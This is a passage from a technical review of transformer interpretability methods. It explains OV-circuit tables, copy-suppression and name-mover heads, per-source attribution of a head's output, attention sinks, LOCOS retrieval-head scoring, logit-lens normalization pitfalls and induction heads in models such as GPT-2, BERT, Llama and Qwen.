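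Results were less clear-cut in a larger model, Llama-2-7b-chat. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told it to answer a factual question without using a certain word, which on some prompts was the answer. They gave every head a suppression score, which compares how a token's embedding changes its own log-odds with how it changes those of other tokens. The ten heads most responsible for avoiding the forbidden answer averaged −1.22 and all the others averaged 0.12, so the responsible heads tended to be suppressors. But L19H13, a head outside this group, attended more to the forbidden word and had a more suppressive table than L31H27, a head in the group.

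The same experiments show that one of the suppressor heads, L27H29, can act on the wrong word. It tends to attend to "California" even when a different word is forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model answered "California" to a question about the Golden Gate Bridge with probability 96.3%. Describing the assistant as "from California" in the instructions lowered that probability to 17.7%.

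### Why the first MLP layer replaces the embedding

McDougall and colleagues did not put the raw embedding into their table. They used

W_U W_O W_V MLP_0(W_E)

where MLP_0 is the first MLP layer. Each column of W_E goes through that layer on its own, with attention switched off, so the result still depends on a single token. They call it the model's "effective embedding".

The reason is that GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Earlier studies had found that when a later head's behavior depends on which token is at a position, the output of the first MLP often matters more than the embedding. In a direct test, McDougall and colleagues subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had written to it, and the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The subtracted embedding is the vector that a table built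 from W_E takes as its input.

A table for L10H7 built from raw embeddings would therefore describe an input that the head hardly uses. The first MLP isn't necessarily the right choice for every model, though. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, and many models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Repeating the subtraction in a new model is a quick way to find out whether its later layers still depend on the embedding.

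### Heads that copy names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first identified L10H7 in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while studying how GPT-2 Small performs a narrower task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they call name movers, perform most of the final step in producing this answer. At the last word, these heads give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the larger their output in the direction of its unembedding row.

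To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the state at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrices, and applied the final normalization and unembedding. Their copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

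Two other heads, one of them L10H7, pushed the correct name down. With the sign of their OV matrices reversed, these negative name movers had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang, Variengien and their co-authors guessed that such heads might hedge the model's predictions and so limit the loss from confident mistakes. The table over the full vocabulary shows that L10H7 pushes down most tokens it attends to, so the effect is not specific to names in this task.

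The same circuit also shows that a copy score leaves out where a head attends. GPT-2 Small has backup name movers, which normally don't copy names to the output but do so when the regular name movers are ablated. Their OV matrices are the same in both cases, but their attention changes. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the regular name movers are already copying it.

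Clean copying also appears outside decoder-only models. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) traces the computation of a small encoder-decoder transformer and finds one dominant output head and two weaker heads that do similar work. The main head's OV circuit outputs vectors that align closely with the unembedding vectors of the tokens it attends to, so the token this head writes is the one it attends to.

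### Heads that write an attribute of a subject

A model cannot answer some factual queries by copying a token from the prompt. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", for example, it has to produce "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined about 1,200 such queries in each of two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using only queries that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they applied the unembedding to the attention layer's output at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer.

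In GPT-2, at least one attention layer passed this check for 68.2% of the queries, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the attention layers' share to 30.2%, so the subject is an important source for the answer. But the heads don't simply pass on what the unembedding would already show at the subject. In the cases that passed, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a reading of the subject's own state, but first in the attention layer's write.

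Geva and colleagues then asked whether the association is in the weights of single heads. They built each head's OV table from raw embeddings and checked whether the answer was among the ten tokens that the head raises most for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head had such an entry in 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these entries were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

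The other 60 to 70% of cases may be due to information that earlier MLP layers add. By the time a head in layer 30 reads the subject's position, these layers have added a great deal about the subject to it. Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's later states with states from early layers and found up to 50% fewer successful cases. A head can write "Apple" because an MLP has put something about Apple into the state for "Beats Music", and a table computed from embeddings will not contain that pairing.

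*Summing Up the Facts* avoids the problem by multiplying the OV matrices by the subject's actual state, taken from a run of the model. Most of its results come from Pythia-2.8b, a 2023 model. The paper defines a subject head as one whose direct effect on the correct answer comes at least ten times more from the subject than from the words that state the relation. These heads tend to be narrowly specialized. L22H17 writes "basketball" for basketball players but doesn't write other sports for other athletes, while L17H2 writes several kinds of fact about a country, including its currency and its cities.

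Subject heads write the same attribute whatever the question is, because their values come from the subject. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". Relation heads attend to words such as "has the capital city" and raise the logits of many city names, with hardly any preference for the right one. Neither kind of head has to produce the answer by itself. When the question is about Germany's capital, "Berlin" can get the highest logit because subject heads raise it as a fact about Germany and relation heads raise it as the name of a capital.

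What a relation head writes may have little to do with the token it attends to. For example, the head can attend to "capital" but affect the prediction of "Madrid". It behaves this way on every prompt of this kind, though someone who saw it could easily suspect a mistake in the code.

### Important heads without a readable output

Recent work on larger models has found that the heads that matter, the heads with large attention weights, and the heads with a readable write overlap but are not all the same heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that the usual search for retrieval heads, which relies on attention weights, is good enough when a head repeats the text it finds but misses heads whose OV circuit transforms that text.

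Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, compared the first two groups in ten models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a picture. Ablating one head at a time showed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the pictures, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They therefore ablated many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model, with one coefficient per head, to predict the logit from which heads were intact. Heads that put more attention weight on the image did not necessarily have larger coefficients.

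A head can also contribute to the model's answer without writing anything that resembles it. *Counting Circuits* (2026) examines how a vision-language model counts objects in images, and finds that about 43 of its 784 heads (5.5%) causally contribute to the count. It reports that many of these heads do intermediate work, such as locating objects or moving information from image positions to text positions.

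A readable output can also be misleading. The same work criticizes AttentionLens, a trained readout that treats each head's output as if it should resemble the model's answer. With this readout, heads across most of layers 14 to 27 appeared to encode the answer, and the few heads that mattered most for counting did not stand out among hundreds of others. Reading a head's output as vocabulary therefore gives a hypothesis about what the head does. Showing whether the model depends on that head requires an intervention such as ablation.

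### When the table misleads

The OV table assumes that the source state holds nothing but one token and that the head's write goes straight to the output.

The first assumption is most likely to hold in early layers and for heads that read little besides token identity. It fails for the attribute-writing heads, which depend on what earlier layers have added to the subject. L10H7 is an intermediate case. Its writes follow the table on most real text, but McDougall and colleagues found that its attention depends on more than the effective embedding. They took the completions on which the head was most useful and kept only the part of the source state that lay along the effective embedding. The head's attention to its most important sources, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The experiment tested keys, not values, but both are computed from the same state.

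Using the real source state from a run removes this assumption, but the result then applies only to that prompt, not to the whole vocabulary.

The second assumption fails whenever a later layer uses the write. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit are a clear example. At the last word, they attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Multiplying an S-inhibition head's write by the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, as it would for any vector, but the list doesn't show the head's effect on those queries. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found two heads in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small whose output directions overlap strongly with those that many later heads use for their keys. A large part of what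 such a head writes may affect later heads' keys rather than directly changing the token logits.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls readings of this sort "illusory", because they pick up a side effect on the direct path when the component mainly acts through others. It recommends following the path the model actually uses. If a head's write reaches the output through the values of a later head, the later head's OV matrices belong in the product, and the table becomes

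W_U (W_O W_V)_later (W_O W_V)_earlier W_E

If the head's output instead changes a later head's queries or keys, it changes where the later head attends, and no table of this kind will describe that effect.

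## Dividing a head's output among the positions it attended to

The OV table describes what a head would write for any token in the vocabulary. On a particular prompt, an analyst usually wants to know which attended positions supplied the vector the head wrote. That vector is a sum with one term per source position, so the analyst can compute the terms without adding them up.

### Three scores for one source

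For one head and one destination i, the procedure needs a single run of the model:

1. Record the head's attention weights A_ij and its value vectors v_j.
2. Multiply each value vector by W_O and by its weight, which gives A_ij W_O v_j.
3. Keep these vectors apart, one for each source. Their sum must equal the head's write, which is a useful check on the code.
4. Give each source a score.

Researchers use three scores for each attended position j. The first is the attention weight A_ij. The second is the length of the weighted vector, A_ij ‖W_O v_j‖. The third is that vector's contribution to the logit of a chosen token t, A_ij (u_t · W_O v_j), which is the product from the hand calculation.

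The three can disagree completely. Suppose a head at the end of "The capital of France is" puts almost all its weight on three sources, and the unembedding row of "Paris" is (1, 0, 0). With invented numbers:

| Source | Weight | W_O v_j | Weighted vector | Length | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.7 | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 0 |
| capital | 0.2 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
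| France | 0.1 | (4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The weight measures how much the head attended to each source, and it is largest for "The". The length measures the size of the vector each source added to the stream, regardless of direction, and it is largest for "capital". The logit contribution measures how much each source directly raised the logit of a particular token, and only "France" raised the logit of "Paris".

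The lengths of the weighted vectors don't generally sum to the length of the head's output. If one source writes (1, 0, 0) and another writes (−1, 0, 0), each vector has length 1, but their sum is zero. Logit contributions are signed and do add up, but they depend on the token t, so a source that contributes nothing to "Paris" may contribute a lot to another token. A contribution can never exceed the length of the weighted vector times the length of the unembedding vector u_t, so a source with a very short weighted vector can't contribute much to any token directly.

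### Separator tokens in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced the length score as norm-based analysis ("norm" is the mathematical term for length). They applied it to BERT-base, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides and has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Their data were 992 Wikipedia sequences, averaging 122 tokens in length. Each sequence contained two consecutive paragraphs, with a special separator token after each paragraph.

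Clark and colleagues had found in 2019, on the same data, that BERT's heads put large weights on the separators, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect, and called this a "no-op", short for no operation. The weights alone could not show whether attending to a separator collects nothing.

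Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the weighted lengths by layer and found that separators generally contributed little. They also compared each attention weight with the length of the vector before weighting, ‖W_O v_j‖. For separators, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be short where the weights were large. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start of the sequence, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

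The −0.69 correlation is calculated across all heads together. Within one head, a source's unweighted vector is the same for every destination, so much of the correlation must come from differences between heads and between texts. The same pattern appears in the averages for each head, where the heads that attend to separators most have short separator vectors.

Frequent words had shorter vectors too. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to limit common words' contributions mainly through the values, which a plot of attention weights would not show.

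These measurements involve no intervention, though, so a short vector could still matter if a later layer is very sensitive to its direction.

### Attention sinks

Decoder-only models show a similar pattern, usually at the first position, where many tokenizers insert a start token with no meaning of its own. Such a position is commonly called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a position that receives a large share of the attention but contributes little. A plot of attention weights can therefore suggest a sink but not establish one, because it doesn't show how much the position contributes.

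The usual explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no position is relevant, and weight on a position with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is very long. The first token still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

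*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head's output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and small when it attends to the start token.

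Sinks receive much of the attention in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the start token on a typical prompt. Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. If "the attended token" means the token with the largest weight, it is nearly always the start token in these models.

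Deleting the sink from the plot and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would make a head with 0.99 on the sink look as active as a head with none there. The sink also affects what the head writes, because it takes weight away from the other sources. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a negligible vector, subtracting its term changes almost nothing, while removing the token from the softmax multiplies every other weight by five. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks take up this weight to keep information from mixing too much between positions. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start token.

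Adding or removing the start token can change the plot more than anything in the text does. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) measured the share of heads whose average attention weight on the first position exceeded 0.3. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share was 98.3% with the start token and 3.4% without it. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 98.8% with the token and 92.2% without it, so heads in that model attend to the first position whatever token it holds.

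Kiya and colleagues trace this second kind of sink to the mask, which lets the first position attend only to itself. That position's attention output is therefore just its own value vector. When they forced position 16 of Llama-3.2-3B to attend only to itself, the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74.2%. The effect was much weaker in Mistral. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, also produced sinks at arbitrary positions, either by changing the mask or by increasing the variance of a token's state.

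Ablation confirms that output length is a better guide to inactive heads than attention to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compared 12 scores for identifying inactive heads on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the heads that a score marked as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best score in 8 of the 14 models was the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Selecting heads by their weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive ones, because a head can also write almost nothing by attending to several positions with short value vectors.

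Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. According to recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, the sink holds structured, global information that affects the model's output. Computing the sink's weighted vector in the model being studied is therefore safer than assuming it is negligible.

Some newer architectures reduce the problem. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as examples, and Su and colleagues describe a family of methods that add a gate to attention. If a gate scales a head's output, the analyst also has to apply it to the vector from each source position, or the vectors will no longer sum to what the head adds to the residual stream.

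### Scoring sources by the token they support

Translation lets us test all three scores against human judgment. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder attends to the source sentence, and annotators can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, tried to recover these links for 508 German-English sentence pairs. In the best layer of a six-layer model, the error rate was 48.6% using attention weights, 41.4% using vector lengths and 26.0% using logit contributions. In a larger multilingual model, it was 96.4% using attention weights and 27.3% using logit contributions. Logit contributions have an advantage because they can be computed for the word in the reference translation even when the model would have chosen another.

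Gema and colleagues use logit contributions to find retrieval heads, the heads that fetch information from a long prompt. They call the method Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. Each test prompt contains a short passage with the needed fact, the needle, among 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of other text. The questions come from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to work out the answer from the needle's meaning and can't find it by matching words. When the model produces a correct answer token y, source j contributes

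φ_j = u_y · (A_j W_O v_j)

with the destination index left out. If the needle has n of the N tokens that the head can see, the head's score at that step is

Σ_{j in needle} φ_j − [n / (N − n)] Σ_{j elsewhere} φ_j

The factor in square brackets scales the contribution from the rest of the context down to the length of the needle. LOCOS then averages the score over all the answer tokens that the model got right. In the paper's worked example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute a total of 58.3. Scaling that total gives 12/2988 × 58.3 = 0.23, which leaves a score of 4.47. Without the scaling, a head that raised the answer's logit slightly from every position could appear not to use the needle.

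The numbers in the Eiffel Tower illustration are invented. In it, LOCOS ranks the head with a weight of 0.08 above the head with a weight of 0.30, because only the 0.08 head raises "Yuki".

Gema and colleagues also prove that attention weights are enough when the factor u_y · W_O v_j has the same value c for every source. Then φ_j = cA_j, and a head's LOCOS score is c times the same contrast computed from attention weights alone. They say heads that copy literally meet this condition. That claim seems too strong, because a copying head raises the answer's logit much more when it attends to a position that holds the answer than when it attends to one that holds something else.

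### Ablating the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by ablating the top heads in six models and measuring ROUGE-L, which compares the generated text with the correct answer, on 800 new prompts. The ablation replaces a head's query with an average one and leaves W_V and W_O unchanged. The head still writes an output, but the text no longer determines which positions it attends to, and its attention becomes roughly uniform.

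In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the heads chosen by the strongest existing attention-based ranking lowered it to 0.292. Under that ranking, a head scores when the token it attends to is in the needle and matches the token the model generates. By this criterion, the best head scored 0.03 on NoLiMa and 0.97 on a literal search task.

This comparison changes two things at once, because LOCOS uses contributions instead of weights and also contrasts the needle with the rest of the context. Gema and colleagues therefore built a control that keeps the contrast but replaces φ_j with A_j. Its top 50 heads brought ROUGE-L down to 0.148. The contrast therefore closes about half of the gap between 0.292 and zero without any information about what the heads write.

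| Model | Heads ablated | ROUGE-L after ablating LOCOS heads | ROUGE-L after ablating attention-only control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Lower values mean the ranking identified heads the model depends on more. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only control did better at both 20 and 50 heads. The two rankings were comparable in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and LOCOS did better in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the write mainly makes the ranking more reliable across models. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't justify ignoring attention weights.

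The test could be circular, since LOCOS selects heads that push the answer's logit up, and removing them must push it down whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they argue also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from outside the needle. Ablating up to 50 of these heads left ROUGE-L close to its original value, as ablating random heads did.

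This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A score can also be negative because the head lowers the answer's logit when it reads the needle, as a copy suppressor might, and we would not expect removing such a head to hurt the answer. A cleaner control would use only low-scoring heads whose total contribution to the answer is positive.

Tests on other tasks suggest that the top heads are not important for everything. With these heads ablated, the models still answered questions about well-known facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as before. But in Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following objects through a long story. On MuSiQue, however, ablating the heads from the attention-based ranking lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo.

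### What the direct path leaves out

A logit contribution counts only the direct path from the head's output to the logits. Later heads may amplify or erase that output, and an MLP may turn it into a vector that supports the answer even though the original did not. Heads that work by changing another head's queries, such as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, can make zero logit contribution from every source position and still be essential.

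The score therefore tends to favour late layers, where fewer components stand between the write and the output. In Qwen3-8B, when Gema and colleagues grouped heads that share keys and values, the ten highest-scoring groups were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. They checked this in two models with activation patching, which copies one head's activation from a run with the needle into a run without it and measures how far the answer recovers. Patching accounts for the effects of later layers, and it also placed most of its top ten heads in the upper layers. But only two of those ten heads were also in the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. The LOCOS list is therefore better evidence about the group than about any single head in it, although patching changes one head at a time and so can miss a head when other heads compensate for it.

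The direct path doesn't fully explain the Gemma-3-27B result either. Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with a tuned lens, a trained correction for later layers. The resulting ranking closed much of the gap with the attention-only control when they ablated many heads, but did worse than ordinary LOCOS when they ablated few.

### Tracing a contribution back to the input

The state at position j also holds information from other tokens, so crediting its whole logit contribution to the token at position j can be quite wrong.

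Ferrando, Gállego and their co-authors offer two versions of the accounting. The simpler one, called Logit, adds up what each position contributes at every layer and assumes that the position still stands for its own token. The other, ALTI-Logit, first estimates how much of each state came from each input token. It treats a state as a mixture of the states one layer below, with shares that sum to 1, and puts the shares for layer ℓ in a matrix C^ℓ. Multiplying these matrices,

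M^ℓ = C^ℓ C^(ℓ−1) … C^1

gives the share of every input token in every state after layer ℓ. ALTI-Logit then divides each logit contribution in the next layer according to these shares.

In their example, the model predicts "time", and the states at positions 2 and 3 contribute 10 and 4 to its logit. The input token "upon" accounts for half of the state at position 2 and a quarter of the state at position 3. It therefore contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6, and the other input tokens contribute the remaining 8. Repeating this at every layer and adding the results gives one total per input token.

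The method can also explain a choice between two tokens, by subtracting one token's contributions from the other's. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference to "report", the noun that determines the verb, while three standard methods based on gradients or on deleting words do not. Ferrando and colleagues ran the same comparison on sets of sentences in which grammar or context identifies the relevant word, using GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. Logit and ALTI-Logit both ranked that word higher than the standard methods did. The two performed similarly overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the relevant word was far from the prediction, especially for subject-verb agreement.

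This evaluation assumes that the model relies on the word a linguist would point to, which may not hold for every sentence. The shares are also cruder than the contributions they divide. If "upon" makes up half of a state, it may not have supplied half of what a later head took from that state, because W_V may pick out the other half. ALTI-Logit can follow information that one head moves and a later head reads through its values, but it doesn't capture changes to a later head's queries and keys. It also doesn't divide the MLPs' own contributions to the logit. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others as a debugging tool.

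## Reading the whole residual stream through the unembedding

Dividing a head's output by source accounts for one write at a time, while the logit lens reads all the writes up to a layer at once. It takes only a few lines of code, but several implementation choices can change which token ranks first. Even with sensible choices, some of what attention heads write barely affects the logits.

### Running the lens

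1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at one position, either just before a layer's attention or between its attention and its MLP.
2. Normalize the saved vector.
3. Multiply it by W_U, which gives one score per vocabulary token.
4. Reduce the scores to something readable, such as the top token, the rank of a token chosen in advance, or a comparison with another distribution.

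The plots in *interpreting GPT* show the state after each complete layer, so a change from one row to the next may come from the attention heads or from the MLP. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by reading the state before each attention layer and again before each MLP. If "France" ranks 400th before attention and 30th after it, the attention layer caused the change, although the comparison can't show which head did it. Both readings have to come from the destination position, not the position of "France".

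The top token is the easiest summary but also the crudest. In one of the GPT-2 plots, the text breaks off after "an aut", and the top token is "oreceptor" in some middle layers before it settles on the correct "oregressive". A plot of top tokens shows a sudden switch there, even if the logits changed gradually. Ranks show more, such as a token's climb from 20,000th to 3rd, which a top-token plot would miss entirely.

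A rank is always the rank of a particular token. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* track the model's own final guess, which shows how close each layer is to the eventual output. Tracking the attended token instead shows how strongly the residual stream favors the token that a particular head attended to. The same residual stream can rank one of these tokens high and the other low.

### What normalization does to the ranking

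Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for LayerNorm. Put into the lens, it becomes

lens_t = (1/σ) (g ⊙ u_t) · (x − μ) + u_t · b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the state's entries, and g and b are the learned scale and offset. With RMSNorm, μ and usually b drop out, and the root mean square takes the place of σ.

Dividing by σ changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. If two tokens have raw scores of 3 and 2, the first is 2.7 times as probable as the second. A state that points the same way but is twice as long gives scores of 6 and 4, and the ratio becomes 7.4. With normalization, both states give the same ratio. A lens that skips the division will therefore give its top token a higher probability when the state is longer, even if the direction is the same.

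Before the division, subtracting the mean lowers token t's score by μ times the sum of the entries of g ⊙ u_t. The ranking can change unless that sum is the same for every token. In the hand calculation, D's row sums to 1.414 and A's to 1, which is why subtracting the mean changed the top-scoring token from D to A.

The scale g can also reorder tokens, as in the hand calculation, and dividing by σ changes how much the offset b matters. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 8 before division, σ is 10, and the offset adds 0.5 to the second. With the division, the scores are 1 and 1.3, so the second token ranks higher. Without it, they are 10 and 8.5, so the first ranks higher.

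Published versions of the lens also differ in which g they use, if any. Datta and colleagues apply the normalization layer that corresponds to each state's place in the model, and each layer has its own g. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) write the lens as multiplication by W_U alone. In a model with RMSNorm, skipping normalization gives the same ranking as dividing by the RMS without applying g. Only the probabilities differ between those two versions, whereas applying g can also change the ranking.

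Large writes increase the divisor, which can make two states hard to compare. Suppose token A has a raw score of 3 before attention, the heads raise it to 4, and the divisor grows from 1 to 2 because the heads wrote a great deal in other directions. The lens score for A drops from 3 to 2, even though its raw score rose. Using the same divisor for both readings, or looking at the lead of one token over another, shows what the attention layer added.

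### The token's own embedding

The residual stream is simplest to read before any layer has run. Ignoring normalization, its scores then come from a single column of W_U W_E. In Elhage and colleagues' zero-layer model, training pushes this product toward next-token statistics rather than the identity.

For each current token s, training lowers the average loss most when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies P(t | s), that is, how often t follows s. Softmax produces those probabilities when

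logit_t = ln P(t | s) + a constant

so the ideal table has these logarithms as its entries. Real tables only approximate it. If the stream has 1,600 dimensions, the product of W_U and W_E has a rank of at most 1,600, far below the size of the vocabulary.

In such a table, a token's own score is usually low. Suppose "the" follows "of" 30% of the time and a second "of" follows it 0.01% of the time. The ideal logit for "the" is then higher than the logit for "of" by ln(3000), or about 8, so unembedding the embedding of "of" gives "the" rather than "of".

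In a deeper model, other paths to the output predict part of the same statistics, and the direct path supplies the rest. The direct path therefore no longer matches the table of frequencies exactly, but there is still no reason to expect it to return the input.

GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding, meaning that both use the same matrix, so the embedding of s is u_s and the entry in row t and column s of the product is u_t · u_s. A token's score for itself is the squared length of its row, which is normally large, so the first state reads roughly as the input token. But another token can score higher. In the four-token vocabulary of the hand calculation, doubling the length of D's row gives B's embedding a score of 1 for B and 1.414 for D.

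Tying also prevents the direct path from learning which token comes first in a pair. Since u_t · u_s equals u_s · u_t, "Barack" adds as much to the logit of "Obama" as "Obama" adds to the logit of "Barack" (again leaving normalization aside). But "Barack Obama" is much more common than "Obama Barack", so a tied model has to use its layers to turn the current token into a prediction. This fits the finding that GPT-2 Small performs no worse when the original embedding is missing after the first MLP.

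Comparing the values in a model's embedding and unembedding matrices takes one line of code and shows whether they are tied. Their names in the code are not enough to tell. A reader of *interpreting GPT* saw that Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 names them separately and concluded that they were different. The reply was that OpenAI's own code uses a single variable for both. Even with tied matrices, GPT-2's first state is not purely a token embedding, because the model adds a position vector before the first layer.

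### What the 2020 plots of GPT-2 showed

*interpreting GPT* reported that intermediate states "almost never look like the input". Early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses about the next token, often words of the right part of speech, and later layers refined the guesses. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and middle layers to turn one into the other.

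Tying the embedding and unembedding weights explains part of the surprise. In an untied model, the first reading would already be a guess about the next token, so there would be less of a jump in later readings.

The original argument for a jump relied on KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, the formula is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

nostalgebraist computed KL(final ‖ layer), the divergence between the model's output and each layer's reading. The value for the input was enormous, the value after one layer was much smaller, and the rest of the decline was smooth. It looked as if the model threw the input away at once and then moved steadily toward its answer.

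Readers objected, and nostalgebraist added a correction. KL divergence isn't a distance, because it changes when p and q are swapped and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so one can't treat its values as steps along a path from input to output. The formula also shows why the first value was so large. In a tied model, the reading of the input puts nearly all its probability on one token. If the final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the input's reading gives it e^−50, that token contributes about 45 to the sum.

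The added plots used KL(input ‖ layer). If the input's reading puts all its probability on token s, this equals −ln of the probability that the layer's reading gives to s. The divergence still jumped quickly after the first layer, but by far less than in the original plot. It stayed below 30, the top of the color scale, while the original plot had values well above that. The rank of the input token also dropped quickly, but it often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

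The post's best-known example is "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by a second sentence that repeats "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it reaches the top. At the first "plasma", however, the word keeps a fairly high rank through the later layers, which nostalgebraist called striking.

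nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. The post also has evidence against this. "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in a passage where "GPT" appeared for the first time, and three commas in the same passage followed very different courses, so the identity of the token can't be the whole explanation.

The model copied "plasma", so it must have kept enough information to identify the word. A low rank at the second position shows that the state there didn't yet favor "plasma" as a prediction, but it doesn't show whether that information was available elsewhere in the model.

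### Writes for another head's keys

Elhage and colleagues found a small circuit in two-layer models without MLPs. There is no reason to expect the unembedding to decode the output of one head in this circuit. The circuit includes what they call induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "plasma" followed "say" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "say" attends to "plasma" and raises its logit.

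To do this, the head has to find a position by what came before it. Two heads share the work:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "plasma" attends to "say" and writes information about "say" into the stream at "plasma".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "say" computes a query from "say". The key at "plasma" contains what the first head wrote, so the two match.
3. The induction head attends to "plasma" and copies it.

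With e for the embedding of "say", the part of the attention score that comes from the first head is

(W_Q e) · (W_K W_O W_V e)

where W_O and W_V belong to the previous-token head and the other two matrices to the induction head. Training rewards a large value here when the two tokens are the same. The lens computes something else at "plasma", u_t · W_O W_V e, and no part of the task requires this to be large for "say". It would even be harmful, because the model has to predict a comma at that position.

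For the previous-token head, a plot of attention weights shows "say" and the lens does not, though both are working properly. For the induction head, the two agree, because the token it attends to is the token it predicts. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to show that attention patterns can be both informative and misleading. Without the link through the keys, they write, "one would totally misunderstand the role of the previous token head".

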